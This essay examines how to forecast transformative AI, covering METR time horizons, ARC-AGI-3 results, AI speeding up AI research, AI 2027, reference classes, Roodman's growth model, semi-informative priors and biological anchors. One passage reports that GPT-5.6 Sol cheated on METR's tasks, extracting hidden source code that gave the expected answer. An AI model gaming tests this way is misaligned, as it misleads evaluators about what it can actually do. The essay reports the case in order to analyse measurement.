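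They then used data up to 2013, when solar panels cost 82 cents a watt, to forecast the price in 2030. Their figures imply a central forecast of about 15 cents, with roughly a two in three chance that the price will be within a factor of 2.8 of that. They gave a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The range is wide, but the forecast comes with a tested estimate of its error, which expert forecasts seldom have. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

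The test makes extending trends look more reliable than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including nuclear power. They needed the whole record to identify those 13, and a forecaster at the time would not have had it. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slower than predicted, though few of the records were long enough to check this. The technologies that improved fastest also improved most erratically, which is relevant to a fast-improving technology like AI.

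A trend also has to be measured in a unit that keeps the same meaning over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in any year, but a television set made in 1990 is a different product from one made in 1950. AI has no natural unit like the kilowatt-hour, so researchers have had to invent one.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

The best-known attempt is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR uses a set of tasks, now 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. If several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. If nobody has completed it, a researcher estimates the time.

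An AI model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, roughly the values that METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The formula then gives an 82 per cent chance of success on a one-hour task, 50 per cent on a 12-hour task and 30 per cent on a 48-hour task. The horizon for 80 per cent success is only about 70 minutes.

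METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, although people often take it to mean how long an AI can work unsupervised. AI systems usually finish much faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an employee who already knows the code might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

### One table, three dates

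In METR's plot of the best models' horizons against their release dates, the horizon doubles at fairly regular intervals, but the doubling time depends on the year in which the trend starts. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times and a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025.

Suppose we want to know when the horizon will reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. That is 31.3 times as long as 320 minutes, so it takes log₂ 31.3 ≈ 4.97 doublings to get there. The last column gives the horizon each trend implies for the date Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

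| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours | Horizon in early February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | July 2028 | 6.9 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | 7.9 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | 9.4 hours |

The same table of results gives dates 17 months apart. Farmer and Lafond found that using a longer history reduced their errors, as it should if the drift stays constant. Forecasters of AI disagree about whether the drift has stayed constant.

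METR measured Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, above all three forecasts. The measurement is too imprecise to show which trend is right, though it seems to favour the fastest. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) points out that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which includes all three forecasts. He concludes that the recent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. That is a range of 2.1 doublings, which would take about six months at the fastest rate and more than a year at the slowest.

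In March METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the correction cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the 320-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 does not. If the correction lowered the Opus 4.5 estimate by the full 20 per cent, the three forecasts for February would fall to between 5.5 and 7.5 hours, and Opus 4.6 would exceed them by more. The forecast dates for reaching a month of work would be one to two months later.

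Other reasonable choices make as much difference. In its analysis explaining the correction, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the publicly available tasks, and it dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. A rough adjustment for errors in the human times gave 7 hours 38 minutes, and both changes together gave 5 hours 20 minutes. A better performance can even lower the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve would have been steeper and the model's horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9.

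Changing the tasks used to measure a trend can also change the trend. In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although it was measuring mostly the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Estimates can shift like this without anyone having made a mistake, because there is no single correct list of software tasks.

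Even so, none of these adjustments is nearly large enough to explain the overall rise in METR's estimates, from under four minutes for GPT-4 to several hours for Opus 4.5. The trend is good evidence that AI systems have become much better at this kind of task, but weak evidence about the month in which they will reach a given level.

### When the measure stops working

The reliability of a time horizon depends on the longest tasks used to measure it. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and by 2026 METR was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR had human times for five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Most estimates are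 within a factor of four of the true length, but the tasks listed as longest are more likely to have been overestimated.

The measure can fail badly, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR (2026) tested the model in June, it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR didn't consider either figure reliable. The gap between them is about 4.6 doublings, nearly as many as it would take to get from Opus 4.5's horizon to a month of work.

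A measure can also stay accurate but stop tracking what people care about. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At a doubling time of 131 days, that kind of work would lag software by about two years. The gap could close faster or never close, but someone forecasting when AI will replace office workers can't rely on the software trend alone.

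METR's tasks are also tidier than the work in most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. AI agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest on the tasks that are easiest to measure, so the measured skills may improve faster than others.

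*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements with longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging which research questions are worth asking is probably a large part of automating science, so a forecast of transformative AI also needs a trend for that skill, and nobody yet has one with a long history.

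### When the curve bends

No exponential trend in the physical world continues forever. Many follow an S-shaped curve, on which growth slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling. On the simplest such curve, the growth rate is

*k* × (1 − *x*/*L*)

where *x* is the current level, *L* is the ceiling and *k* is the growth rate at the start. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth is 1 per cent slower than on a true exponential, and at 10 per cent it is 10 per cent slower. With measurements that may be wrong by a factor of two, nobody would notice either. METR says that it has seen no sign of horizons growing more slowly and that small differences in the data would lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. The lack of a bend so far therefore says little about when one will come.

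Limits are easier to find in what keeps the trend going. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training its best model and triples the amount every year. After five years it would be spending $243 billion a year, after seven years $2.2 trillion, and after eleven years more than the world economy produces in a year. Spending must slow well before then. Growth in the supply of computation could slow even earlier, whatever investors were willing to pay, because chip factories and power stations take years to build.

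In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that AI companies are already investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. They also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers can partly get around this in mathematics and programming, where models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work, but in biology they may have to wait for experiments.

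Progress may also accelerate. The trend that starts in 2023 reaches a month of work in September 2027. If the pace doubled on 24 November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5 came out, that date would move five months earlier, to April 2027. If the pace halved instead, the date would move nine months later, to June 2028. A forecaster who is unsure about the pace should therefore allow more room for a later date than for an earlier one.

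### When a low score hides a jump

Some trends mislead because they rest on very few data points. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score among leading AI models was about 0.5 per cent. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports a score of 62.7 per cent for a model OpenAI released in September.

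Someone who looked only at the March scores could reasonably have thought that AI was years away from playing these games well. The rise looks less abrupt in terms of odds, the ratio of what a model scored to what it missed. The odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, roughly tripling every month in both periods. The same effect makes some language model abilities seem to emerge suddenly.

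The tripling shouldn't be taken as a law, because it rests on three scores from different models, and the last one depends heavily on the software around the model. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in its memory. Forecasters also couldn't have used the tripling in March, when they had only one score. They should admit that a score near zero is compatible with both slow and very fast progress.

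### When AI speeds up AI research

The cause of a trend can also change, as it would if AI systems took over much of AI research from people. Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant early sign of rapid gains to be how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, explain how this might work. Better AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems. Against this, discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The balance depends on a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*. In a simple version of the model, doubling all the research done so far makes AI systems 2^*r* times as efficient, and more efficient systems do proportionally more research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

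2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last and progress gradually fades. If *r* is 1, the pace stays the same. At 1.2 each doubling takes 11 per cent less time, and at 1.9 it takes 28 per cent less.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed it down, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the estimates come from limited data on human researchers, and other constraints could well slow progress. Researchers need computation for experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause such an acceleration. Training a leading model can also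 take three months or more. And if AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only ten times as fast.

Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for a runaway acceleration, though they expect newer systems to be close. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

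The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. People still ran the research and mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls, employees said that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. If they were anywhere near right, most of the gain in individual productivity did not carry over into faster model progress.

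Readers have good reason to be cautious about the finding. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic invited the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public. A reputation for rapid progress could be valuable at such a time, though the finding could also attract regulators.

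Outside tests give a more modest picture of what AI can do alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took about $2,500 of human labour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The best two gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and the others little or nothing. Anthropic's models may have accelerated research by helping people who already knew what to try, which this experiment did not measure.

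The change may also be hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi observes that someone who looks only at released models could argue that ability jumped once and the underlying pace stayed the same. The acceleration is clear only if you include Anthropic's unreleased models. A public trend can therefore be out of date for months before anyone outside the company can know it.

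### A forecast that builds in acceleration

Forecasters who expect the pace to change can include that in their models. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it with a forecast based partly on extending the trend in METR's time horizons. The forecasters chose many of the other values by judgment, including how long a horizon AI would need to replace programmers and how much AI would speed up research along the way.

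The blogger titotal criticised this model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One of the main objections was to a version of the trend in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. This seemingly small change alters the forecast completely. If the first doubling takes six months, the times add up as follows:

| Doublings needed | Every doubling takes six months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
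|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 10 years | 4.4 years |
| 30 | 15 years | 4.8 years |
| Unlimited | Never | 5 years |

On the accelerating curve, the horizon becomes infinite after five years. Raising the target from 20 doublings to 30 makes the required horizon about a thousand times longer but delays the forecast date by only five months. The date therefore depends much less on how good AI is now, or how good it needs to be, than on the assumption that each doubling will take less time than the last. titotal argued that the forecasters had given too little evidence for that assumption.

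Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. An AI that could do everything people can would also have no limit to its horizon, so at some point the trend would have to rise faster than an exponential. These are reasonable arguments for eventual acceleration, but they do not establish when it will start or how strong it will be. When METR compared curves on data up to March 2025, an ordinary exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite at a fixed date.

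The AI Futures Project has since replaced its model with one that represents the automation of research in more detail, and a METR researcher has published a simplified version (METR, 2026). A more detailed model makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but forecasters still have to choose values for quantities nobody has observed, such as how productive research would be with no human researchers.

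In early 2026 the group graded its scenario against what had happened in 2025 and found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three. But by November, thezvi considered the acceleration that METR had found at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons cover different periods, and the group averaged many measures while thezvi looked at the speed of research in one company. Anyone who had used the 65 per cent figure to push back the scenario's remaining dates would have been relying on a trend less than a year old.

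## Which past events are a fair comparison?

Trends in AI go back only a few years, so people forecasting decades ahead often turn to other parts of history. They ask what became of earlier technologies that seemed about to change the world, or how often economies have been transformed. This approach is called the outside view, and its results depend heavily on which events the forecaster picks.

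Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and philosophers call the problem of choosing between them the reference class problem. In a hypothetical example from the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, nine in ten English people become less healthy when they move to Madeira, but nine in ten people with tuberculosis become healthier. Both statistics can be correct and both apply to an Englishman with tuberculosis, but they support opposite conclusions about whether he should move.

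The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For an English person with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, that would be other English people with tuberculosis who moved there. Transformative AI has no past cases, so forecasters have to choose among many wider classes. One is economic transformations on the scale of farming or industry. There have been two in about 10,000 years, which implies about a 1 per cent chance of another in the next 50 years. Counting inventions that large, well-funded industries were trying hard to produce would give a much higher figure.

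### Earlier waves of AI hype

AI has disappointed people before, so today's excitement may end the same way. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this comparison for Open Philanthropy by finding old predictions and reading them in context.

Some early predictions about AI really were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date back 16 years, expecting a machine far more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years.

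Other famous predictions are weaker evidence of hype. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People seldom quote the rest of the passage, where he expected humans to keep an advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could roam the moon for months.

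The 67 computer scientists surveyed in 1972, near the end of this period, were much more cautious. Only 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50.

The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems rather than human-level AI. Companies bought these programs to apply specialists' rules to narrow tasks. One helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser found only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues that expectations had risen too high.

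The history of AI contains one clear wave of excessive optimism about human-level machines, which isn't enough to establish a base rate. The published predictions are also a poor sample. Of the 65 that Muehlhauser classified, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews. Armstrong and Sotala's finding that people tend to predict human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead is also based on whichever predictions someone happened to collect.

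A count of AI's early failures leaves out why the early critics were right. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods AI researchers were using. Muehlhauser expected to find the critique weak, but concluded that it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, whose components would work in groups, with no single component having an easily described job. Neural networks are somewhat like this. Anyone who cites the failures of the 1960s as evidence against neural networks needs to show that the old objections still apply to these newer systems.

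Some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament apparently did rely on the comparison. Peter McCluskey, a participant who was unusually worried about AI, described his experience in a post quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He recalled that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He thought this was understandable for people who followed AI through the news, because to them AI would seem to have been overhyped for 75 years and always about 30 years away. He could not get them to look closely at why he disagreed. With 59 questions to discuss, they had little time for any one argument.

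McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament, and there is evidence against his explanation. Astral Codex Ten also quotes a response, apparently from the organisers, that expecting another AI winter was not the main reason superforecasters worried less than experts. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI remained very low, so most of their doubt was about what AGI would do. But they did underestimate how fast AI would progress, and the hype comparison may have contributed to that error even if it had little to do with their views on extinction.

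### How often technologies jump

The history of other technologies provides many more cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity had been rising by two units a year when it reached 600 five years ago. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so it reached 800 95 years early.

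They called a jump large if it was worth at least a century of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable. Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had at least one large and robust jump. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat this figure as a loose upper bound for technologies in general.

The same data gives several other base rates:

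| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many trends had a large, robust jump at any time? | 32% |
| How many such jumps did an average trend have per year? | 0.001 |
| How many new data points were such jumps? | 1.4% |
| How much of the total progress in an average trend came from them? | 14% |

Both figures are accurate, so a forecaster can sound alarming by quoting the first or reassuring by quoting the second, which implies about a 1 per cent chance per decade. For a forecast about the next ten years, the rate per year is clearly more relevant, although many of the trends include long stretches of ancient or medieval history when little happened.

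The causes of the jumps are more informative than the count. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused the large, robust jumps. One was the development of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy, and the United States had spent the equivalent of $23 billion developing them.

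Some jumps came from crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly far enough. The first to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Someone who watched the speed and range of aircraft could have seen this jump coming, though it would have astonished anyone who watched only the record for crossing the Atlantic. AI could produce similar surprises when a model becomes just reliable enough to do a job alone.

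The choice of measure matters too. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. That was a jump of about 2,000 years of progress for short messages, but a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

The study includes two trends from AI: the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and accuracy in recognising images. Neither contained a jump of even ten years' progress. AlexNet, which convinced many researchers of the value of neural networks in 2012, was less of a break in image recognition than its reputation suggests, but the study had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

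These findings give some reason to expect gradual progress on most measures. They provide almost no evidence about when AI will become transformative, because a steady trend can reach that level quickly if it is steep. AI Impacts counted a jump in chess programs' performance based on whether their rate of improvement suddenly changed, regardless of how fast they were already improving.

### Steady growth or accelerating growth

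Since transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, economic history may be a better comparison than the history of other machines. But two parts of economic history support opposite forecasts.

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time without much changing the long-run rate. Someone who goes by this record would expect AI to help growth continue at roughly the same pace. They would not expect any technology to produce the 30 per cent annual economic growth that some forecasts of transformative AI imply.

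Over thousands of years, however, growth has accelerated enormously. The world economy doubled in size between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings may have taken millennia. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Without its random shocks and some smaller terms, the model is

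growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is the size of the economy, and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* were zero, the growth rate would be the same at any size, and growth would be exponential. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, so each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46 per cent and the next doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the last.

These doublings add up to a finite time, as do those of the accelerating time horizons in the *AI 2027* forecast. If the most recent doubling took 19 years, the economy would become infinitely large by roughly 2060. Roodman's full model gives an earlier median date, 2047, because the economy has recently grown more slowly than his long-run curve implies.

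Roodman calls an infinite economy crazy, but he takes the result as a sign that growth may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Output could rise dramatically, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy could collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. He also points out that economists can explain acceleration more easily than steady growth, which standard models produce only if economists assume it. The explanation for acceleration is that more people have more ideas, everyone can use an idea at once, and better technology supports more people.

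This kind of curve has failed before. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1 per cent a year. A reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's account for a general audience, argued that a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer had also failed. The model fitted population well for a million years, then stopped working a couple of centuries ago, when people who became richer no longer had more children. The reader considered it natural for models of early growth to fail this way.

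Ships give a smaller example. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. According to Grace, it was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the size of British warships had been following a curve much like Roodman's, one that would reach infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Nobody built a larger ship for the next 40 years, at least by many measures.

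Roodman's curve could still be useful if AI restored the feedback that broke down. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that growth can stay steady when new ideas become harder to find and the number of researchers keeps growing exponentially. It can accelerate if more output produces more researchers. Rich countries no longer turn extra output into extra people, but they could turn it into computers that run AI researchers. That is a reason to think the long series is relevant, but it depends on an argument about what AI could do, which the series can't confirm.

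The model's confidence is also hard to take seriously. It puts the chance that growth never explodes at about 1 in 10^69, but that figure assumes the model is correct. Even a 1 per cent chance that it is the wrong kind of model would matter far more. Estimates of ancient output are also partly guesswork. The long series is good evidence that growth doesn't have to be steady, but it does little to support the 2047 date.

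### Counting the years of failure

People have been trying to build human-level AI, without success, since a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked what someone should predict from little more than that fact. He called the result a semi-informative prior, a starting estimate made without using almost anything known about how AI works.

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes the basic model. Each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, so each failure makes a low chance more likely. The forecaster has to choose how long a trial lasts, when the trials began, and how likely success seemed on the first one. This first-trial probability, *f*, represents how easy the problem looked before anyone had tried.

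The chance on the next trial follows from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in the eighteenth century. Pretend that, before the real trials began, there had already been one success and *v* failures. The estimated chance of success on the first real trial is then one in 1 + *v*. Setting this equal to *f* gives 1 + *v* = 1/*f*. After *n* real failures, there have been *n* + 1/*f* trials in total, real and imaginary, with only one success, so the chance on the next trial is

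1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

To find the chance of success within ten more trials, first find the chance that all ten fail. The next trial fails with probability (*n* + 1/*f* − 1) / (*n* + 1/*f*), and each further failure adds one to the top and bottom of this fraction. When the ten fractions are multiplied together, almost everything cancels, leaving (*n* + 1/*f* − 1) / (*n* + 1/*f* + 9). Subtracting this from one gives

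10 / (*n* + 9 + 1/*f*)

With 70 failed years since 1956, the results are:

| First-trial probability | Next year | Next 10 years | Next 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 23% |
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 41% |

The last row uses Laplace's original rule, which treats success and failure as equally likely at the start. It implies a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI in the first year and a 98 per cent chance within 50 years, which even Simon didn't expect. The other two rows are more sensible.

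Seventy years of failure can be weak evidence. If *f* is 1/300, the failures reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who always thought the problem was very hard has learned almost nothing from them, because they never expected success by now. The failures are strong evidence only against the view that the problem would be easy.

Counting years gives 1966 and 2026 the same weight, although far more people and computers now work on AI. Suppose the number of researchers has grown by 10 per cent a year since 1956 and continues to do so. Researchers will then do 1.6 times as much research in the next ten years as in the previous 70. If each trial is a seventieth of all the research so far, there have still been 70 failures, but the next decade will contain about 112 trials instead of ten. With *f* at 1/300, the chance of success within the decade rises from 2.6 to 23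 per cent.

This calculation also has problems. The first trial would now cover the field's first 26 years, so there is no particular reason to keep *f* at 1/300. Discoveries may also get harder as a field grows. To allow for this, a forecaster could count a trial each time total research grows by 1 per cent. If research grew steadily at 10 per cent a year, each year would contain about ten trials, and the next decade would be no more likely to bring success than the last. The forecast would rise only if growth accelerated, as it has for the computation used to train AI. Deciding what counts as a trial therefore requires a theory of how AI progresses, which the method was meant to avoid.

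Davidson combined counts based on years, researchers and computation. Karnofsky gives Davidson's central estimates as 8 per cent by 2036, 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100. Counting years alone, with *f* at 1/300, would have given about 4 per cent by 2036, so the growth in researchers and computation probably accounts for much of the difference.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because there was never a clear-cut first trial that could have a sensible probability. Nobody can observe that probability, *f*. But anyone who thinks decades of failure make success unlikely has assumed how likely it was to begin with, and using the formula at least requires them to state that assumption.

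*f* can also be tested roughly. Davidson chose his values for it partly by looking at how often other ambitious projects had succeeded. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested that the same prior should then work for other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. If *f* is 1/300 for all of them, about one in seven should succeed within 50 years of the first serious attempt. Someone could check this against a list of such projects, though the list would have to include those that people have forgotten.

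### Comparing computers with the brain

The human brain is the only thing known to have human-level intelligence, so some forecasters ask when computers will match its computing power. Muehlhauser found that all three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 used this approach, extending trends in computing power up to an estimate of the brain's.

The most detailed version is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. A system has to learn as well as match the brain's speed, so Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using several biological comparisons that she called anchors.

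One of Cotra's anchors is the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs 10^24 in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Another anchor is the computation performed by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10^41 operations. Other anchors fall between these two and combine a model roughly the size of a brain with what researchers know about how much data neural networks need. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, which produced a wide range of possible computing requirements.

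She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, based on how fast chips would become cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount required, and how much a company or government would be willing to spend. Her median date was about 2050. Karnofsky summarised the report as implying more than a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2055 and about 80 per cent by 2100.

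Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI moved from about 2050 in 2020 to about 2040 in 2022. One reason was that she now had a lower bar in mind, AI that could automate AI research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that evolution and engineers solve problems so differently that we can infer almost nothing about the resources one will need from the resources the other uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI should have appeared as soon as computers could draw 20 watts. He noted that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a comparison with the brain to predict human-level AI around 2010. In his view, AI's future depends on methods nobody has invented yet, and the computation they will need has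 no fixed relation to the brain's.

The distance between Cotra's anchors supports this objection. The evolution anchor is 10^17 times the childhood anchor, or more than 56 doublings, so if the useful computation that developers can afford doubles every year, the two anchors give dates more than 56 years apart. Google's PaLM had passed the childhood anchor by 2022, according to Wei and colleagues' figures, but it was not transformative. A date between the extremes depends mostly on how the anchors are weighted, and Cotra set those weights by judgment.

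Karnofsky replied that he used the report as a rough bound, not to pinpoint a date. He thought transformative AI would probably come by the time developers could afford to train a brain-sized model on a very large scale, and might come sooner if they found a better way. This is a reasonable answer to the argument about 20 watts. Birds prove that heavier-than-air flight doesn't require impossible amounts of energy, even though a wing doesn't show engineers how to build an aircraft. But the bound holds only if present methods would work at that scale, which is much of what people disagree about.

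In early 2026, Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He credits Cotra with foreseeing the importance of scale and the present boom, and thinks events have mostly vindicated her assumptions against her critics at the time. But he considers the headline date of the 2050s no longer plausible and says the current debate is over dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A few months later, the LEAP panel's median expert still gave a date outside that range, 2050, for a demanding form of AGI, assuming it arrives this century.

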